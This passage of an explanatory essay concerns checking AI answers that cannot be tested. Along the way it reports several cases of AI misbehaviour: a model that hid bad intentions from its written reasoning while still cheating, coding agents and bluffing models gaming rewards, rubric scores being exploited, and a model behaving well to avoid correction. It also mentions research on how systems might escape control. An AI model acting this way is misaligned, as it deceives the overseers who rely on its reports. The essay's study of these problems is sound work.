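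Someone who asks a model for ten business ideas and admires three of them is in the same position as the first reviewers. Their enthusiasm is a reason to try one if they can afford a small trial, but it isn't much evidence that the idea would work. They could go on believing in an idea indefinitely if they never try it.

### Safety research on systems that do not yet exist

Some ideas can't be carried out yet. For example, alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and part of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist. Carlsmith wants AI to do much of alignment research, but worries about how people would tell whether the AI's work was good.

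He divides research by how people can evaluate it. Sometimes they can measure progress with a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, people judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and they have a fairly strong record of getting this right. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or formal proofs. These categories depend on which checks are available, not on how abstract the idea is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

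Much alignment research is empirical. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model hid the intentions and still cheated on its tasks. Other researchers can repeat an experiment like this on the models they have, often within days. Carlsmith expects such work to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or physics.

He is mainly concerned with the conceptual part, which includes working out how a future system might escape human control and writing safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). A safety case for an unbuilt system includes claims about behaviour that nobody can observe yet. Waiting for the eventual outcome is a bad way to check the argument, because there may be no second attempt if a mistaken safety case allows a catastrophe. By contrast, a developer can start again if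 a mistaken idea about making models more capable ruins a training run.

As models improve, some questions that could once be discussed only in theory become testable. For example, researchers can now test on real models parts of the idea that a system might behave well to avoid correction. But a result from today's models is evidence about a later system only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and the claim that they are alike is itself conceptual. Experiments can also rest on assumptions that nobody has noticed. Suppose a researcher finds that a model deceives people in 5 per cent of conversations using one method and 20 per cent using another. The researcher might conclude that deception depends on the setting, when in fact the second method counts jokes as lies, and repeating both measurements would not reveal the error.

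Carlsmith still thinks that empirical work can help with the conceptual kind, because researchers can test the people and systems that do the evaluating. For example, they could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps readers find them. This would give a real pass or fail, which is not available for the argument itself. But readers who find planted mistakes may still miss ones that nobody planted. Tsui's models missed most of the errors that had arisen naturally, which is a reason for caution.

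## Judging whether success on testable tasks carries over to untestable ones

Someone who cannot test an answer may rely on the model's record instead. Suppose the user with the photographs has asked one model for 40 scripts over a year, and 38 of them worked. Writing the scripts was a testable task, meaning that someone can check the result easily and reliably once the work is done. The user may feel that the model has also earned some trust when it explains why the port declined or argues that eating meat is wrong, although those answers are not testable.

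Success on testable tasks is good evidence of success on untestable ones only if three conditions hold. First, both kinds of task must draw on the same abilities. Writing a script takes step-by-step reasoning and knowledge of a few heavily documented commands, while telling the story of the port requires recalling obscure facts. Second, the errors must have similar causes. A script that renames photographs may fail because it doesn't allow for two taken in the same minute, whereas a model gets a minor port's history wrong mainly because there was no pattern to learn. Third, training must not have made pleasing answers more likely than correct ones. Pleasing code is mostly correct, since people dislike scripts that crash, but a tidy story about silt can please readers just as much when it is false.

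A record of working scripts is, by itself, only weak evidence that a model is also good at local history. Before asking for any scripts, a user might give a 30 per cent chance that the model is good at both code and local history, 50 per cent that it is good only at code, and 20 per cent that it is good at neither. A year of working scripts nearly rules out the last possibility. But the first two predict working scripts equally well, so the chance that the model is good at both rises only to about 38 per cent.

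### Training by trial

How developers train models gives some idea of realistic numbers. Pretraining, which *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* by Toner describes as a type of imitation, involves no trials. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems and a program tests the results. One round of GRPO, a common version, goes roughly as follows.

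1. The developers choose a problem with an automatic check, such as a programming exercise with tests or a mathematics problem with a known answer.
2. The model makes several attempts, say eight, which differ because it chooses words partly at random.
3. The program gives each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass ends up with +0.75 and each fail with −0.25.
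5. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

Fluency does not raise a wrong answer's score. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Otherwise, each round makes a small correction to the model, and a training run contains many thousands of rounds.

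Developers cannot use this process to train a model to explain the port's decline, because no program can check at step 3 whether silt or customs duties drove the merchants away. They could use it for some factual questions, such as the date of the port's charter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists database lookup as a possible check, alongside unit tests and proof checkers. A database cannot settle a disputed cause or a moral conclusion. Training on code still changes parameters that the model also uses to write about ports, so it may make those answers better or worse, but it does not reward the model for getting them right.

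According to the same guide, this kind of training can go wrong only if a model finds solutions that pass without being correct, as some coding agents do. The guide doesn't consider rewards that also cover claims a program cannot check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) asked small models whether Python functions were correct or buggy. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input that made the function fail, and a program confirmed the failure. A model that answered "correct" earned its reward without a check, which represented real cases where tests miss a bug.

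Let *r* be the reward for a confirmed bug, *b* the reward for answering "correct", and *p* the chance that the model's input exposes the bug. On a buggy program, the honest answer earns *pr* on average and the bluff always earns *b*, so honesty should survive training when

*pr*/*b* > 1.

If both answers earn one point and the model's inputs work three times in four, bluffing earns more on average. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven set-ups covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". No run ended in near-total bluffing when the ratio of the reward for honesty to the reward for bluffing was above 1. Below 1, honesty collapsed unless the model's honest attempts improved fast enough to catch up. Too high a reward for honesty also did harm. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

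In one of the logic set-ups, the researchers could still read the right answer from the internal signals of a model that had stopped giving it, so the model was not bluffing because it lacked the right answer. The researchers had deliberately built the flaw into the reward, and none of the models had more than about 4 billion parameters. But the reward arithmetic does not depend on model size, and it shows how a model can learn to give a high-reward answer instead of a true one.

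### Wei's claim about what AI will master

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei claimed that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He predicted that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check. Later that year Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly argued that what matters is how far an AI can "practice" a task.

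Wei names five properties that make a task easy to train on. The renaming script has most of them, but the port has hardly any.

| Property | Renaming script | Cause of the port's decline |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the user has specified the names | Historians may disagree |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | An afternoon in the record office, at best |
| A computer can check many solutions at once | Yes | No |
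| The check closely tracks quality | Only if the test photographs include awkward ones | Surviving records may not settle it |
| It is easy to rank solutions from better to worse | By the share of photographs with the right name | Only by opinion |

Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei gives the examples of an essay, which can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes years to test but only a moment to propose.

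Wei's evidence for the "law" is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to check, and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular, so there are few unsolved ones to compare. Nobody has measured a proportion either. But the mechanism is plausible, and it leads Wei to expect a "jagged edge", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to check. If he is right, the user's 38 working scripts come from the area where the model is strongest and are a poor guide to the quality of everything else it writes.

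The claim is about tasks that developers train on directly. It doesn't cover how far the improvement spreads to other tasks, and developers can also train on answers that no program can test.

### Grading answers without a test

One substitute for a test is a reference answer written by an expert. This works well for a number or a name, but a good explanation can differ from the reference in almost every word. Another substitute is a model judge, which reads the answer and scores it. Developers often use a reward model, a judge trained on examples of which answers people preferred. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) note in *Compute as Teacher* that when judges simply rate an answer from 1 to 10, their scores are inconsistent and favour long, fluent answers, and models in training learn to exploit the scoring.

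A rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer, makes the judge's work more specific. For a question about mildly high blood pressure, Jayalath and colleagues give this example:

1. The answer acknowledges the user's symptoms.
2. It suggests changes to diet and exercise.
3. It recommends seeing a healthcare provider.
4. It avoids a definitive diagnosis.
5. Its tone is empathetic and appropriate.

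An answer that meets every criterion except the fourth scores 0.8. Yes-or-no questions like these are easier to answer consistently than "Is this good?", and a person can see which ones an answer failed. But none of the five is about whether the advice is right. A kindly worded answer that recommended seeing a doctor and replacing table salt with sodium bromide could get full marks, because the replacement is a change to diet.

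Jayalath and colleagues had the model write its own rubrics. The model answered each question several times, and a frozen copy merged the attempts into one answer and wrote grading criteria based on it. A separate judge then applied the criteria. Models trained this way scored better on health conversations graded with physician-designed rubrics. However, the training used no external feedback, so a mistake shared by all the attempts could become a requirement in the rubric.

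*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on a fixed rubric for too long can raise its score without consistently improving its writing. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short stories. Its rubric score rose almost to the maximum, but another model, GPT-5.2, did not consistently rate its stories above those of the untrained version. Some of the stories repeated phrases or contained stray words in other languages. The researchers also trained models on a single criterion, such as a coherent plot. Performance on that criterion kept improving for all 200 training steps, while the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

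To fix this, they added a new criterion every 100 steps and had the judge compare pairs of stories instead of scoring each one. The resulting stories beat the original model's 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for the fixed rubric. GPT-5.2 judged these comparisons too, and on a second benchmark the choice of judge affected the result. Rubric scores rose from 45.4 to 50.1 with GPT-5.2 as judge but slipped from 40.8 to 40.0 with Claude 4.5 Opus, although Claude still picked the new stories more often in direct comparisons.

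Motwani and colleagues therefore also asked three professional annotators to compare 500 pairs of stories each. The annotators preferred the new version 70.5 per cent of the time. All three agreed on 70.8 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance, so they were clearly responding to something in the stories, but they still split on nearly three pairs in ten. Motwani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts on creative writing reached an agreement of about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers' preferences are arguably what quality consists of in fiction, but they don't make an answer about the port true, and three graders who all liked the story about silt would agree perfectly on a false one.

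### Experiments on transfer

Reasoning ability does seem to carry over between tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the type of reward between copies.

| | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
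| Trained on mathematics with an automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Trained on chat requests with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved the model's code by 24 points, although the training problems included almost no programming. It also improved answers to open-ended requests, but only about half as much as training on such requests did. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable problems, from a range of subjects, did not close the gap, scoring 30.3. The open-ended scores come from a model judge, which may favor the same qualities as the reward model. These scores measure how highly the judge rates an answer, so an answer about the port could score higher without being any more accurate.

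*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest gain on tasks that need little reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, and its average on four such tests rose from 45.7 to 53.2. Its score on one of the four, HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented material, rose from 35.7 to 40.7. When the researchers instead trained the base model to imitate another model's solutions to the same problems, the average fell to 29.0 or lower.

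More than half of the overall gain came from one test of answering questions in conversation, where the untrained model had scored only 10. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50. Scores this low suggest that the model often failed to answer in the required form, so part of the improvement may come from following the format better. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing open models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere.

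Results on factual recall depend on the full sequence of training stages. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with versions that did not reason at length. All four models that had learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning scored higher than those versions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard factual quiz, compared with 23.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. The three trained by reinforcement learning alone scored between 5.6 and 29.9 percentage points lower on another quiz, TriviaQA, with the largest fall in MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, from 45.4 to 15.5 per cent.

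*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports the opposite result for DeepSeek, with R1 hallucinating much more than V3 on three other benchmarks. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest that such studies disagree because longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong and because models differ in how willing they are to answer. In the 58 sources they reviewed, they found no controlled comparison in which one change both improved reasoning and made factual claims less reliable. They point out that this leaves open whether the trade-off exists.

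Better reasoning also cannot make up for false premises. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), attempts at SimpleQA questions were correct 41.4 per cent of the time when the reasoning contained no invented facts, and 26.4 per cent when it did. Some of that difference arises because models invent more facts on harder questions, but even among attempts at the same question, those with invented facts were correct less often.

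The strongest evidence that training on testable tasks can do harm elsewhere comes from testing whether models admit ignorance. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They then asked questions that have no answer, including 1,032 factual ones such as where all aliens are located. Every model said "I don't know" less often after the training, even though it was instructed to say when it did not know. They then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems made unsolvable, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table shows how often each model then answered "I don't know" to the factual questions.

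| Model | After ordinary training | After training with 10% unsolvable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% |

So a habit learned on mathematics, good or bad, carried over to factual questions, and a small change in the reward determined which habit the model learned. The model that declined 99 per cent of the impossible factual questions might also have declined many factual questions that it could have answered. The study could not detect this because all of its answerable questions were mathematical.

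Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, suffers for a similar reason. Training that rewards right answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models became more confident during this training and that their overconfidence got worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) adds that a model tends to have similar confidence across its attempts at a question, which leaves few well-calibrated attempts to reinforce.

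Developers can reward calibration directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), models stated their confidence in each answer and earned a higher reward when that confidence was accurate, which improved calibration even on unfamiliar kinds of question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead used a separate stage of training on examples. On unfamiliar questions, the model became less overconfident overall, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy fell from 46.9 to 25.5 percentage points. But it became slightly worse at indicating which answers to doubt, as the chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 65.7 to 61.2 per cent.

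Most of these experiments used small open models, while the companies behind the main chat systems mix many kinds of training, so the effects may be larger or smaller in those systems. A better design could fix that, but researchers would still have to grade answers to measure transfer. They use quizzes with known answers, or judges, and nobody has measured how well skill at code carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

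### What a good record supports

If 38 of the last 40 scripts seemed to work, the user can expect the next script of a familiar kind to work about as often, though some of the 38 may contain errors that nobody noticed. This record applies only to the model that wrote those scripts. Yao and colleagues show that training can improve reasoning models while making their recall worse, so when a new version writes better code, the user has no grounds to assume that its answers about history have improved too.

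Parts of an untestable answer may require the same skills as writing the scripts. If the user pastes in the port's customs accounts and asks for the total wool exports in each decade, or asks whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, the model's success at writing working code is some reason to expect a competent answer. The experiments on transfer support this, and the user can check the totals anyway.

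Success on testable tasks is very weak evidence that the model recalls facts correctly, because the experiments conflict even on whether training on such tasks makes recall better or worse. If someone has checked 20 dates and names from the model's answers about similar ports and found 14 right, that 70 per cent is a far better guide to the next date or name than the scripts' 95 per cent success rate. Explanations of why something happened may well be less accurate than names and dates, since they depend on several facts and on how the model connects them.

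A user whose model has written many working scripts can expect it to give a clear and well-organised argument on a moral question. But the scripts provide almost no evidence about whether the argument's conclusion is true, so they shouldn't make the user less willing to reject it.

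## Checking claims that cannot be tried out

If a model has written working scripts for a year, that is very little evidence that it is right about a medieval port, but the user can check its claims about the port in other ways. Six checks are worth trying, in roughly this order.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Break the answer into parts and test those you can | Wrong dates, names and sums | False links between true parts | Minutes |
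| 2. Predict what unseen evidence should show, then look | Plausible stories that don't fit the evidence | Rival explanations that predict the same thing | An hour to an afternoon |
| 3. Open the cited sources | Invented sources, and real ones that don't support the claim | Mistakes in the sources themselves | A few minutes each |
| 4. Ask for the best case against the claim | Overlooked objections and alternatives | Objections the model doesn't know or can't find | A minute, plus time to check the objections |
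| 5. Compare independent answers | Guesses that change between attempts | Errors that the models share | A few minutes |
| 6. Ask an expert | Misread evidence and missing context | Questions on which experts disagree or lack evidence | A fee or a favour, and perhaps days |

Records, measurements and cited sources come early because they come from outside the model. Objections from a model and answers from other models are quicker to get, but may contain the same mistake. An expert comes last because the other checks often narrow a vague request for help to a question the expert can answer in five minutes. Someone telling the story at dinner can reasonably stop after looking up a date or two, but someone printing it in a leaflet should at least open the sources.

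### Evidence from outside the model

Most answers contain something a user can test. The accountant thinking of retraining as a nurse can look up the course fees and the starting salary, and perhaps spend a few days on a ward. An argument against eating meat may include a factual claim about how farms keep pigs, which the reader can check.

Correct details can make the rest of an answer seem more reliable than it is. If an explanation depends on four claims, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66 per cent. Even if they are all true, the explanation may still be false. For example, a harbour can silt up and its port can lose its trade without one causing the other.

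A prediction can test that link. The user picks something else that should be true if the explanation is right and would probably be false otherwise, writes it down, and only then checks. Writing it down first matters because people can easily make an explanation fit facts they already know. A model can suggest predictions, but the user has to find the evidence elsewhere.

Readers need to open the sources a model cites because many citations are wrong. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access and found that only about half of the legal norms they cited were correct. The others were the wrong norm or did not exist. The models whose answers were most relevant to the question tended to be less accurate, so relevance was no sign that an answer was right.

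Web search gives the user links to open, but the linked pages may be wrong. In *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate* (2025), Willison describes an example from Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check online information. Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, usually recognised a common piece of misinformation about a photograph but occasionally repeated it. When it did, it was accurately summarising false web pages, not inventing the claim.

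Readers therefore also need to find out where a page got its information. Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes a class in which students checked whether a study showed that chocolate improves memory. AI Mode linked to an article about the study, and the students followed the links to the journal. The study's highlights mentioned flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate.

### Asking for the case against

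Many teachers and librarians use SIFT, Caulfield's routine for checking web pages: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage and trace claims to their origin. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield adapts it for chatbots. The user first pastes in the claim to give the model context, and does not need to read the reply. The user then asks for "the evidence for and against" the claim.

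Caulfield's example is a post blaming the bowling company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. AI Mode's first reply mostly restated the post. Its reply to the follow-up also gave the company's side, including a claim that one busy Saturday of casual play can bring in about $60,000, while a league brings in about $50,000 over 36 weeks. When Caulfield asked for the evidence without first pasting in the post, the answer was closer to advice on whether to go bowling there.

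Caulfield ran more than a thousand tests, graded them with a program he had built, and found that almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average. Requests for evidence were the most useful for his purposes. He gives no figures for the improvement, and his program may have favoured answers that set out both sides. The user also still has to check the evidence. Many of the citations about Bowlero were to Reddit, and Caulfield says he would trace the $60,000 figure to its source before relying on it.

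For historical questions, he suggests asking the model to read the material as a historian would. He did this with a scene from the 1927 film *Wings* that people often call the first gay kiss in mainstream cinema. AI Mode gave other possible readings, including that films of the time allowed men to show unusual affection at a deathbed. Students can then look for evidence for each reading, such as other deathbed scenes.

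The request should be a neutral question. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested three models, including GPT-5, for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It found sycophancy in replies to statements of belief but almost none in replies to questions. "What is the evidence for and against silt as the cause?" is therefore safer than "I'm fairly sure it was silt." However, in a very small test, Caulfield found that the question "Are you sure?" was a bad follow-up.

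*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) tested whether seeing both sides helps people judge an answer. The researchers gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, expecting the problems to be too hard for them. Each participant saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

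| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

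The evidence that two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones is encouraging but weak. Palod and colleagues conclude that only these explanations, which give arguments for and against an answer, really helped. But people who saw the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly, and accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, those who saw the full reasoning did slightly better than those who saw the two-sided arguments, at 58.9 per cent correct compared with 56.7. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily explain a difference of seven points.

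Participants were poor judges of which explanations helped. Of the different kinds, they most often said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written it after the answer was given. It was also the only kind of explanation associated with accepting wrong answers more often.

A model that is asked for objections will usually produce some, even when the answer is right. In one of the study's examples, the case against a correct answer was mostly a list of slips someone might have made, such as getting a sign wrong, and didn't identify an actual mistake. Useful objections to the story about the port would give the reader something to look for, such as a change in duties.

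### Why agreement is weak evidence

Asking the same question several times in separate chats can expose guesses. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which was enough to show that its answers were guesses. But if a model has learned a mistake, it may repeat it every time, as coding agents did when all five of their patches for a problem were wrong in similar ways. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which a model consistently favors one wrong answer and gives it in most of its attempts.

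In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to hard multiple-choice science questions. At least 40 of the 50 answers agreed in 77 per cent of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those. In a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, the majority answer was wrong 36 per cent of the time when at least eight of ten answers agreed. Some of the questions may have had faulty answer keys. Greater agreement was only weakly associated with greater accuracy.

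A second company's model may lack the first one's peculiarities but still share many of its errors, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. In Ding's newer test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong, about twice as many as expected by chance.

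Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much a second opinion helps. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors, which is zero if they err independently. The chance that both accept the claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, two independent models will both accept only 4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.25, the figure Gorbett and colleagues report for the written answers of 15 open models, both will accept 8 per cent. That is twice as many as with independent models, but still fewer than one model would accept alone.

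Choosing models from different families made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal signals. Errors were less correlated across families than within them (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent. With another way of reading the signals, the share was slightly higher across families than within them.

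They also describe a check that needs no answer key. The user asks about a claim and its opposite in separate chats, and a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check revealed 30 to 78 per cent of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were as consistent as correct answers would have been.

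Larger panels have limits too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives more support for relying on agreement. Its panel's unanimous answer was counted as wrong on only six of 198 science questions, and only four of those were genuine errors. All four came from conventions or assumptions that the models shared, so adding another model that shared them would not have helped.

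Many real harbours silted up, so several models might give silt as the reason for a port's decline even if they have no information about that port. Agreement on an unusual detail, such as a petition from a particular year, is better evidence because separate guesses would rarely match. The user should also avoid showing one model another's answer. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that agreement between chat models depended strongly on whether they could see each other's answers. On a disguised version of a familiar puzzle, models that reasoned before answering agreed almost completely but were mostly wrong.

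### Experts and the methods of a field

An expert may notice that a document doesn't mean what it seems to, or that the user has asked the wrong question. Experts can help more when the user brings the evidence already found and asks something specific. On a moral question, a philosopher can say whether the argument relies on a hidden assumption or a step that other philosophers would reject.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) proposes building this kind of checking into software. The system turns an open question into a tree of decisions. Someone who asks "Should we fear death?" might first choose whether to consider what death takes away or what facing it is like. Each choice leads to further questions and eventually to different answers. The trees for philosophy questions averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers.

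A model then checks the tree and repairs the parts that fail. It looks for missing options, options that contradict earlier choices, and steps that commit the user to more than the chosen option stated. These checks cover the steps that lead to an answer, unlike a rubric for finished answers. A philosophy professor helped set the standards for philosophy, and other experts helped set those for poetry and AI alignment. The checks matched the experts' verdicts on new test cases 91 per cent of the time.

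Five students tried the philosophy version. Each spent up to 20 minutes developing a position with ChatGPT and wrote a short essay, then explored a tree for up to 20 minutes and revised the essay. All five made changes:

- One reversed their answer to whether being identical differs from being indistinguishable.
- One changed their conclusion about whether struggle matters in admiring a person.
- One added deliberation as a requirement for a genuine choice.
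- One separated different meanings of "Should we fear death?" before answering.
- One kept the argument and added two open questions.

The students always used ChatGPT first, so some of the changes may have come from having more time to think. Nobody outside the study judged whether the essays had improved. One student found the tree helpful but worried about "losing the plot". Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, checked and repaired the trees, so its checks may have missed options that it had left out when writing them. Most importantly, a tree can contain opposite answers that both pass the checks, so passing does not show that an answer is true. A user can get some of the benefit in an ordinary chat by asking which assumptions an answer depends on and how the answer would change without each one.

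### Back-testing forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast for 2070 yet, but a user can back-test the approach, which means testing how well it would have worked in the past. The user chooses a past date, withholds everything that happened afterwards, asks for a forecast and compares it with the outcome. For the house by the sea, the user could supply local sea-level records up to 1990 and ask for the level in 2025. The forecast should at least beat a simple rule, such as assuming the sea will keep rising at its previous average rate. One success could be luck, so the user needs to repeat the test for other places and dates.

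The main risk is that the model has already seen the outcome. Its training text probably covers the years after 1990, and telling it to ignore them does not remove what it learned. Suppose a model already knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions about past events and correctly forecasts 60 per cent of the other 70. It will score 72 per cent overall, which overstates its forecasting accuracy by 12 percentage points.

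*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found signs of this in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some forecasts were so close to certainty that the models had probably seen the answers. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis without the questions that seemed to have leaked, which left 414 of the 568. The average correlation between the models' errors was still 0.78, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one.

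A fairer test uses events that happened after the model's training data ended, with web search switched off. These events usually cover only a short period, and success over a few months is weak evidence that the model can forecast 2070. The user could instead have the model write a formula and apply it to the old records, but the model may choose a formula that fits what it knows happened later. Recording forecasts now and waiting avoids this problem, but it works only when the outcomes will be known soon enough to be useful.

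### Checking the story of the port

Suppose the walking group wants to print the model's explanation in its leaflet. The port and its records are fictional, but customs accounts like these survive, with gaps, for many English ports from the late thirteenth century onward.

The user first divides the answer into four claims: the harbour silted up in the fourteenth century, larger ships could no longer reach the quay, the wool trade moved to a rival port, and the silt caused the move. Before looking at any records, the user writes down a prediction. Silt obstructs large ships whatever they carry, so if it drove away the wool trade, wine ships of the same size should have stopped coming at about the same time. If a change in wool duties caused the move instead, the wine ships should have kept coming.

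The model cites two websites. Both took the story from an 1887 guidebook that gives no source, so together they count as one weak source. The user then spends an afternoon in the record office and finds an archaeological report on the harbour.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Customs accounts for both ports | Between the 1320s and the 1340s, yearly wool exports fell from 2,000 sacks to 400 here and rose from 700 to 2,100 at the rival port | The trade moved, mostly in the 1330s |
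| Records of wine imports | Large wine ships used the quay until the 1360s | Large ships could still reach the quay when the wool trade left |
| A petition to the king from 1362 | The town complains that ships have to unload outside the harbour | Silt was probably a problem by then, though the town wanted lower taxes and may have exaggerated |
| Sediment cores from the harbour | A thick layer of mud built up, starting at some point between 1320 and 1420 | The harbour silted up, but the dates are too broad to show whether this came before the wool trade left |
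| A charter from 1331 | The rival port began charging a lower local duty on wool | A rival cause existed at the right time |

The prediction about wine ships failed, which counts heavily against silt as the reason the wool merchants left but doesn't show what the reason was. When the user asks for the evidence for and against silt, the model suggests plague, war with France, a general shift from exporting wool to cloth, and the change in duties. The plague arrived in 1348, too late to have started a decline in the 1330s. A general fall in wool exports should have hurt the rival port too, but its exports tripled. War could still be the reason if raiders attacked only this port, so the user needs to look for reports of raids.

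Three other models give silt as the cause. Their agreement is almost no evidence, since they may have learned the guidebook's story or produced a common explanation. An archivist confirms that the user has read the accounts correctly and finds no record of a raid before 1340. However, the archivist knows of no letter in which a merchant explains the move. The lower duty is now the best explanation, although the evidence for it is mainly timing.

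The leaflet should show how certain each claim is. It could read: "Most of the wool trade moved along the coast in the 1330s. The harbour also silted up, but large ships were still using the quay when the wool merchants left. A lower duty at the rival port may have attracted them, though we have found no record of their reasons." If nobody has time to visit the record office, the group should leave out the cause or write, "A chatbot suggested that silt drove the merchants away, but we have not checked this." Neither version should say "Historians believe" unless somebody has read what historians wrote.
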